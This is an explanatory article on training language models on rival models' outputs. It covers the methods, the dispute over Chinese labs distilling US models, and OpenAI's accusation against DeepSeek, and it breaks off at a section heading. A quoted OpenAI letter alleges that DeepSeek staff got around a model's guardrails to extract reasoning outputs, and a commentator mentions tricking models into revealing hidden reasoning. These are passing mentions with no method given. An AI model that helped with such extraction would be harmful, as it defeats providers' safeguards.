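# Training on Frontier Models' Outputs: How Far It Lets Followers Bypass Compute and Secrecy

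## What it means to train on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, those outputs are mostly text. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the responses, and trains its own model to write similar ones. The student is usually the weaker model, and its developer hopes to narrow the gap in ability cheaply.

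Most distillation is uncontroversial, and much of it happens inside one company. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper to run (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled several small models from its own R1. Academics distil commercial models too. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, reports that people largely accept this as long as the result does not compete with the teacher.

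Training on another model's outputs becomes contentious when the teacher and student models belong to rivals. The leading developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and their terms forbid customers to train competing models on the responses. Training that breaks such terms is called unauthorized distillation, though companies that complain of it prefer the term "distillation attack". OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in 2025. Since then, the debate has been about how much it helps a fast follower, a developer that lets others reach an ability first and then reproduces it sooner and more cheaply. Distillation might let such a company stay close to the frontier models, the most capable of their time, without the chips or know-how used to build them.

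### Three stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, and repeats. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to improve these probabilities.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most compute. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in a body of text, which for a frontier model runs to trillions of words. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but behaves oddly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows a pretrained Llama model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with other officeholders,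 a gambling law and a note on the calendar. A model that has been through the later stages answers in two sentences.

Developers can add a teacher's outputs to pretraining as extra text, or use the teacher to clean and rewrite documents they already have. The size of pretraining corpora limits this. OpenThoughts 3, one of the larger public collections of teacher-written reasoning, holds about 10 billion tokens by Lambert's estimate, well under one per cent of a corpus of trillions.

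The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. This is the most natural place to use a teacher, because it can write the responses that people would otherwise have to write. Lambert thinks that stronger models now write better responses than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, and that around a million prompts are enough for excellent post-training.

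In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts, and training pushes it towards those that score well. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, a rule-based program checked the final answers (or ran test cases, for code), and training made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Training at this stage used no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

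The attempts are on-policy data, which means the model being trained has to write them itself. Another model can supply the questions and grade the attempts. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, stresses that generating attempts takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Compute is the amount of calculation a job needs, which determines the chips and time it requires.

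On-policy data, which the student model generates itself, can be useful even when a better model's text is for sale. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are superb but come in positions a novice seldom reaches. A student that makes an early mistake in a long solution ends up in a situation its training never covered, and is then more likely to make another. In the classic analysis of imitation learning, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the sequence's length. Lambert applies that result to language models only as an analogy, because its assumptions do not fit them cleanly.

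### Matching probabilities and matching text

The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to compress a large, slow network, or the average of several, into one small enough to serve to many users. In their method, the small network learns from the probabilities the large one gives to every label, including the wrong ones. With images, these probabilities carry information that a label such as "BMW" does not. The large network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

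Such probabilities are often too small to influence training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened them. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. With $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Take three options with logits of 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. At $T=5$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the order of the wrong options now makes a difference to the student. Training then minimizes

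$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's on every option. (A high temperature shrinks the training signal by about $T^2$. The factor in front restores it, so the developer can add an ordinary loss on the correct label and keep the two in balance.)

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 errors when trained alone, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, they removed every 3 from the small network's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After they corrected one setting that had made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

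Matching a teacher language model token by token requires its probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The teacher's owner has those probabilities, but an ordinary API customer gets only the text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes this as the practical situation with GPT-5 and Claude, whose logits and internal workings stay with their owners. Lambert mentions a second obstacle. Token-by-token matching often requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies may not.

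So the customer trains on sampled text. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's response, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to each token that the teacher in fact wrote. This is the ordinary next-token loss of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Only the author of the text has changed.

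Training on sampled text pulls the student towards the same target as training on the teacher's full probabilities, as Thinking Machines also points out. This is because, averaged over many sampled responses, $L_{\text{text}}$ equals a constant plus a standard measure of the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole responses. The follower gets less information from each response, though, because it sees only the chosen token at each position, while the owner would see a probability for every token.

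*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared training on a teacher's outputs with matching its probabilities in machine translation. Students in the first group trained on the single best translation found by searching the teacher's outputs. Although that translation held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German to English, these students beat probability-matched students on English to German and did about as well on Thai to English. The result is evidence about the training loss but little evidence about how far a rival could get, because the models were small translation models and the same people controlled both teacher and student.

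A follower with only text access can also go beyond imitation. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a student generate its own responses, trained another network to distinguish them from GPT-5-Chat's, and rewarded the student for responses that this network scored highly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also starts from the student's own responses and uses the teacher's text as the standard for judging them. Both approaches train the student on-policy without the teacher's probabilities, though the follower must supply the compute to generate all the student's responses.

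### One question, from teacher to student

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a teacher model's response to a school mathematics problem: if Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, how far has he driven in nine years? The teacher first writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes a final answer. In the trace, it restates the problem, works out that nine years are 108 months, and notes that a year has three four-month periods. It multiplies 37,000 by 3 to get 111,000 miles a year, then multiplies that by 9. After the trace, it gives the answer, 999,000.

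To turn this into a training example, the follower stores the question as the prompt and the trace and answer together as the response, with markers to show where the reasoning ends. The loss counts only the response. Suppose the text so far ends in "37,000 ×" and the teacher's next token is "3". If the student gives "3" a probability of 50%, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at 1%, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make "3" more likely there, does the same for the teacher's token at every other position in the response, and then moves to the next of perhaps several hundred thousand examples.

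The API customer sees only "3" at that position, but the teacher's owner could also give the student the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher had given "3" a probability of 90% and "27" a probability of 6%. Nine years contain 27 four-month periods, so 37,000 × 27 is a correct and shorter way to reach 999,000. A student trained to match the probabilities would get a hint of that shorter method.

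The customer also gets text it doesn't want. This trace opens chattily ("I'm trying to figure out...") and calculates a figure of 108 months that the final multiplication doesn't need. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, describes the general problem that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone, and a small student spends part of its training on the phrasing. Filtering helps with some of this. A follower that already knows the answer can discard every trace that doesn't arrive at 999,000, and Lambert calls choosing prompts and filtering responses crucial.

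### What a follower can take

The mileage question can yield five kinds of material.

| What the follower takes | With the mileage question | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "999,000" and nothing else | Supervised fine-tuning, or an answer key for reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning traces | The steps from 37,000 to 999,000 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Records of tool use | The teacher writes a line of code, runs it, reads the result and continues | Supervised fine-tuning |
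| Grades of other outputs | The teacher marks the student's own attempt | Reinforcement learning |
| New tasks | The teacher invents more problems of the kind, with answers | Reinforcement learning, or prompts for fine-tuning |

Reasoning traces are the outputs followers most want, so several providers now hide them or show only a summary. Records of tool use matter more as models take on longer jobs, such as fixing a program over dozens of steps, where a model trained on the final answer alone would learn little about how to reach it.

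A teacher model's outputs include grades, which are easy to overlook. When developing R1, DeepSeek had its own earlier model, V3, compare pairs of responses, four times per pair, and trained a scoring network on 66,000 of the pairs. A model can also grade against a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, which extends reinforcement learning to questions with no checkable answer. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs about a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, for rubric grading, and that rival laboratories also seek tens of thousands of new tasks. A student that takes only grades and tasks from a teacher doesn't copy its sentences, so the student's prose need not resemble the teacher's.

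### Bypassing compute and bypassing secrecy

People who say that distillation lets followers catch up may mean that it bypasses compute or that it bypasses secrecy. A follower bypasses compute by gaining an ability without the computation its first developer used, and bypasses secrecy by gaining the ability without learning or discovering the unpublished method behind it.

Training on another model's outputs can save a follower compute without revealing how that model was trained. Suppose a company finds, after many failed runs, a way of doing reinforcement learning that makes its model good at long proofs, and a follower fine-tunes a student model on that model's traces. If the student then writes good proofs, the follower has skipped both the failed runs and the successful one, though it still doesn't know how the training worked. If the traces only give the student a start and the follower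 must run large-scale reinforcement learning itself, it has saved some compute but needs a working method of its own.

Toner divides what an AI company has to protect into the finished model's weights and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model. Algorithmic secrets can be as short as a sentence, and often leave with researchers who change jobs. Distillation mostly concerns data. According to Toner, it can speed up or skip phases of development, but it only works as part of a larger training process and cannot reproduce an entire model.

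The compute used in distillation includes what it takes to run the teacher. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small model learned mathematics from 400,000 teacher-written responses. Generating the responses took an estimated 8.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and training the student on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰, so the teacher accounted for roughly 70% of the total. When a follower buys responses through an API, that part of the computation runs on the provider's chips. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute that a company can pay for as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster.

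Anthropic, a party to the dispute, makes the stronger claim that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but it does not give the fraction. Estimating it requires deciding whether the first developer's costs include abandoned experiments or only the final training run, and whether the follower's costs include pretraining the student.

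## Three views of how much it matters

Most of the argument is about Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Some people think this practice is central to the companies' progress. Others think it helps, but that most of the progress comes from the companies' own training. A third group considers the practice ordinary and thinks the people raising the alarm are protecting commercial or national interests.

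### Distillation as the core of the followers' strategy

The boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI develop models. It comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. The agencies grant that the technique itself is legitimate and useful.

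The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the collection. By their account, the companies spread requests over several routes, switch automatically when a provider blocks one, and check whether the provider is degrading its responses. Presumably nobody would build and maintain such a system for a marginal benefit. The agencies say the companies get much shorter development times and lower costs. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

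Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a follower that collects a rival's reasoning traces can improve its own model well beyond the subjects it asked about, because general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about them. It gives no figures for either finding.

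The security researcher Thomas Dullien, a critic of the accusers, illustrates the saving on his blog, addxorrol (2026). If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts during reinforcement learning, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce ten solutions. Suppose the finished model solves the problem nine times in ten. A follower with access to it can then buy ten solutions with about 11 requests, without paying for the leader's search.

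Ben Thompson, a business analyst, thinks this advantage has grown as reinforcement learning has become more important. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in July 2026, he argues that Chinese companies can use frontier models as teachers instead of building reinforcement learning environments from scratch. (An environment is a task plus the software in which a model attempts it and is scored.) Thompson quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who credit the Chinese companies with world-class researchers and strong pretrained models. They say distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong pretrained model into a near-frontier one. Distillation could then supply a small share of a Chinese model's total ability and still explain much of that model's lead over American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

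Anthropic argues that distillation makes US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China look weaker than they are. The controls are meant to protect the American lead. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the national security law publication Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. Yet Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average since 2023, and some observers conclude that the controls don't work or that good engineering gets around them. Anthropic replies that the followers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, those advances don't show what the companies could do on their own with limited access to chips. Anthropic adds that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well as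 direct training.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare the resulting misjudgement to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly thought the Soviet Union had overtaken them in missile production. They accept that Chinese companies make real advances of their own, and that how much ability distillation transfers is unclear and disputed. They consider the problem urgent because the gains could compound. Developers now use coding models to speed up AI research, so a company that distils a better coding model today starts from a better position when it builds the next one.

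ByteDance is a useful case for this side. Citing reporting by The Information, Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken it. But a company can fall behind for many reasons, which also makes comparisons between countries hard to interpret. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, includes an index of model performance in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. On that index, China's gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. SCSP cautions that such figures cannot separate the effect of distillation from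 that of China's own engineering.

### A head start before reinforcement learning

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and the textbook on post-training, argues that distillation helps but isn't decisive. His example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. A follower could start by fine-tuning its own model on a frontier model's solutions to physics problems, which Lambert thinks is probably very useful. But the follower must then generate and filter more training data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. These later steps now account for more of the final performance than they used to, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important.

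In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the benefits of distillation are "jagged": they can be very large for an ability that the follower has no established way of training, and much smaller elsewhere. He granted that the larger collections of outputs Anthropic had reported could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training abilities.

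Lambert therefore disagrees with Thompson, who thinks distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows. A frontier model could grade the student's attempts during that stage. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand reply that a big run involves millions of attempts, perhaps tens of millions. Having a model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow the run down. A smaller grader, running on or near the training chips, might do just as well.

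They have two further reasons for doubt. The first is that researchers who build open training sets have had little success improving them by switching to stronger teachers, and a leading set still relies on QwQ-32B, a small and by now very old model. The second is that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with the best Chinese open-weight models by training on their outputs, but nobody has.

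Lambert and Brand tentatively offer several explanations for how the Chinese companies have kept up. The companies have more chips than before, including some in other countries. Their research teams focus on a single model, and they serve fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more compute for training. They may also benefit from following an approach that others have already worked out. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, Lambert attributed the model to good execution in data, algorithms and the other known ingredients. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes "at most" a relatively small part to distillation.

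Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, put the case more strongly in June 2026. Millidge says openly that Zyphra also distils other companies' models. Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes to reinforce, and a teacher's solutions are an efficient way to get them. But a company can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the best attempts, and repeat. DeepSeek managed without a teacher's reasoning in the R1 experiment described earlier, which used reinforcement learning alone.

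Dullien's example shows why training without a teacher takes more compute. Millidge argues that the extra compute is seldom what holds a company back. It is harder to create varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, to check its answers reliably, and to keep a large training run working properly. A follower has to solve those problems itself, with or without a teacher.

Millidge also thinks American companies do something similar with people. They pay data vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts, but another model's answers are far cheaper.

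Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, reached a similar conclusion after visiting most of China's leading AI laboratories. He sees distillation as a way to make up for a shortage of good data. China has no full-fledged industry of data vendors, and researchers at one laboratory told visitors that the vendors they had tried were poor. The shortage is worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, while laboratories inside Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent can use data from the rest of the business.

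Xu therefore expects the loss of distillation to be "a temporary setback", worst for the independents. The business of selling data has low margins and is easy to enter, so Chinese vendors would appear once there was enough demand. Lambert and Brand had heard of some by July, though they weren't sure how much to trust the laboratories' earlier claims to buy so little data. Anthropic's later accusations fit Xu's division less well, because Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data. Xu had allowed that such companies might distil too, but thought they had less need to.

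### An ordinary practice and an interested alarm

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations altogether. In July 2026, after American officials spoke of investigations and sanctions, it accused the United States of politicizing technology and stigmatizing Chinese companies. In September it answered the agencies' advisory in a statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technical method that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. It calls condemning Chinese companies for it a double standard, and attributes the condemnation to a wish to suppress competition and monopolize computing power.

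China's Ministry of Commerce says American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Yet the ministry also denies that Chinese companies distilled American models at all, as CSET notes in its introduction to the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The two claims are in some tension, but the ministry's defence of distillation as normal practice doesn't depend on the denial.

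Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) develops that defence. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, and nobody called it a national security threat. The memo attributes the change in attitude since then to money. A single training run for a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and the investment earns a lower return if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply, so leading companies want the government to protect them. According to the memo, Washington wants to preserve the story that Chinese progress is borrowed from America.

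The memo's Cursor example is weaker than it looks, because the American coding company built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5 model, not by training on a rival's outputs. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* offers closer parallels. It describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. It also reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

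Some defenders also accuse the leaders of trying to deny followers the means they used to get ahead. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of this in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of distillation too. The Fudan memo adds that Anthropic itself agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books.

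According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US administration treats small-scale or authorized distillation as an ordinary part of AI development, but regards industrial-scale distillation as theft when companies use fake accounts, evade controls or break a provider's terms.

Lambert's complaint in *The distillation panic* (May 2026) is narrower than the ministry's. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it makes a standard technique sound criminal. He still thinks providers should be able to stop customers from tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer meant to hide, and that stopping them matters to the American lead, but he would call such behaviour jailbreaking or abuse.

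It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. Suppose a researcher uses GPT's outputs to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, uses that model to convert a large collection of documents, and trains a new model on the converted text. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT. He worries that hasty rules would deter academics and small companies from this kind of work, or cut them off from Chinese open-weight models that nobody could quickly replace.

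### How the views combine

Whether distillation helps a great deal and whether it is objectionable are separate questions. Every combination of answers has a defender.

| | Objects to how followers get the outputs | Sees training on outputs as ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a large advantage | Anthropic; NSA, CISA and FBI | Thompson; Dullien |
| It helps but is secondary | Lambert | Millidge; Fudan University |

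Thompson calls the advantage big but questions whether distillation is bad. The frontier companies built their models from the knowledge on the open internet, and he finds it hard to say whom distillation wrongs. He wants the United States to bar terms of service that forbid it, at least for American companies. Dullien also accepts that training on a leader's outputs is much cheaper than repeating the leader's search. He thinks this is simply a drawback of selling access to a closed model, and that the companies have recast it as a moral outrage.

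Lambert is sympathetic to Thompson's proposal but thinks it rests on a factual mistake. He fears that people who want restrictions will take up the claim that distillation is increasingly important and ignore the proposal.

### The questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to six questions.

- What did the followers collect? Nearly all the counts come from the companies making the accusations, and the Chinese ministry denies the charge. Even outside observers disagree with the US government on particulars. NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

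- How much ability does it transfer? Anthropic thinks better reasoning carries over to subjects the follower never asked about. Lambert and Brand expect a gain of a few months in a specific area.

- How much compute does it save? A teacher's solutions can replace a long search, but perhaps only at the start of training. Anthropic and Lambert also see the link with chips differently. Anthropic says large-scale extraction needs advanced chips, whereas Lambert sees paid access to a model as a substitute for chips a company can't get. Both would keep restricting chip sales.

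- What does it reveal about the leader's methods? The agencies say followers extract "proprietary functionalities". The Fudan memo replies that outputs can't convey a model's architecture or the techniques that make it efficient to run. Xu has even suggested that letting some distillation continue might keep followers behind, because a company that relies on it may never learn how to lead.

- Is it wrongful? The answer may depend on the provider's terms, the use of fake accounts, or who has a right to a model's outputs. It may also matter whether the companies complaining had permission for their own training data.

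- Can anyone stop it? Thompson thinks this nearly impossible while companies sell access to their models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects government action to have limited effect, because resellers make money from ordinary Chinese customers and collect training data as a by-product. Wildeford and Bearman think that sanctions, identity checks and better detection could at least make distillation much more expensive.

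## OpenAI's 2025 accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled the leading American models and had cost far less to build. The following Monday, AI-related technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025).

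Within days, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had built R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. US officials have since repeated the accusation with growing confidence, although almost none of the evidence is public.

### The first claims

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks didn't describe the evidence. As Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, Sacks attributed the evidence to OpenAI, so his statement doesn't independently support OpenAI's accusation.

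OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. It told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). In a separate statement, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. It gave reporters no details. Headlines were firmer than the statements, as in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025).

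Unnamed people told Bloomberg that security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had seen a group take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed the group might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The timing fits, because DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it built R1, that December.

But the researchers saw only traffic. A provider can record which account sent a request, how the customer paid and what the model replied. It can't see what the customer did with the reply, so it has to infer that someone used it for training. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the accounts, the prompts, the amount of data or the models involved. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond.

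### OpenAI's letter to the House committee

The fullest public version of OpenAI's case against R1 appeared in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. After meeting American industry leaders, the committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models. It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid for them through international banking channels that hid who they were.

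The committee also quoted a letter from OpenAI, which made four claims:

- DeepSeek employees got around guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract "reasoning outputs", which can be used for distillation.
- R1's reasoning has structures and phrases that resemble those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data.
- DeepSeek probably also used leading open-source models to create training data.

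OpenAI presumably based the first and third claims on its own records of requests. The second is harder for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI hid o1's full traces, leaving little to compare with R1's. A resemblance could also arise without copying, since two models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems may both learn to check their work and start again after a mistake. The fourth claim concerns other developers' models, and OpenAI described it only as likely.

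OpenAI also claimed less in the quoted passage than many readers thought. It wrote that employees extracted outputs that *can* be used for distillation, but not that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The committee has the letter on file but published only this passage, which gives no dates, amounts or names of OpenAI models.

OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek, rather than an American laboratory, was the first company to deploy a model that replicated its o-series reasoning models. That speed suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, but its researchers had already introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1 came out.

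The committee's wording varies in how certain it sounds. It qualified its finding as "highly likely" but described the aliases and accounts as fact. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it dropped the qualification and presented DeepSeek's use of unlawfully acquired training material as something the report had revealed.

### DeepSeek's answer

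DeepSeek gave a detailed answer in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In the supplement to the paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had pretrained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. However, they noted that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from other models that way. They said they hadn't intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

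DeepSeek's account of the later stages runs as follows:

1. R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems.
2. DeepSeek kept the solutions that were readable and had correct answers. V3 and human annotators helped to rewrite them in a more natural style.
3. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these solutions and put it through reinforcement learning.
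4. The resulting model wrote solutions to a much larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones.
5. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, factual questions and translation, and used the whole collection for further fine-tuning.

If this description is accurate and complete, OpenAI's models wrote none of the solutions from which R1 learned to reason. Outsiders can't check, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data. The description also leaves room for OpenAI's outputs to have entered the training data in other ways. In the second step, an unnamed language model, which may well have been V3, rewrote part of the data. Some of the 200,000 other examples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, which is also unpublished. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has also said that it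 obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. A supplier could have used OpenAI's models without DeepSeek's knowledge.

DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's accusation. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it didn't address the allegation that its employees had also used OpenAI's models to grade responses and filter data. In the supplement, DeepSeek names V3 as the judge for some of the 600,000 solutions, but it doesn't name a judge for every other dataset.

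Two outside researchers found the answer fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, an AI company, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples, but weaker evidence that it didn't use them, since a company may use such examples to save work even when it could manage without them.

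*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published on Springer Nature Communities by a critic of the Nature paper, calls for compulsory documentation of training data and independent audits rather than just a denial.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Some of the popular suspicion of DeepSeek arose because users noticed that V3, released in December 2024, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is what one would expect from a model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

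A model trained on web text would also be expected to call itself ChatGPT. By 2024 people had posted a great many ChatGPT conversations online, including some in which it described itself. After a question such as "Which AI model are you?", a probable continuation is therefore "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI." The model has no other information about who built it unless its developer supplies it.

Developers usually teach a model its name during post-training. DeepSeek's supplement lists "self-cognition" among the subjects of R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples, alongside writing and translation. A model that gives the wrong name may therefore have had too few such examples, or ones that didn't cover the user's phrasing. A distilled model may also give the right name, because it can be taught its name in the same way. A careful follower would also use a simple text search to delete every mention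 of ChatGPT from the responses it collects.

So when a model calls itself ChatGPT, this shows that its training data included ChatGPT's text, which DeepSeek admits. It is very little evidence that anyone at DeepSeek collected that text through an API.

### The reasoning that o1 didn't show

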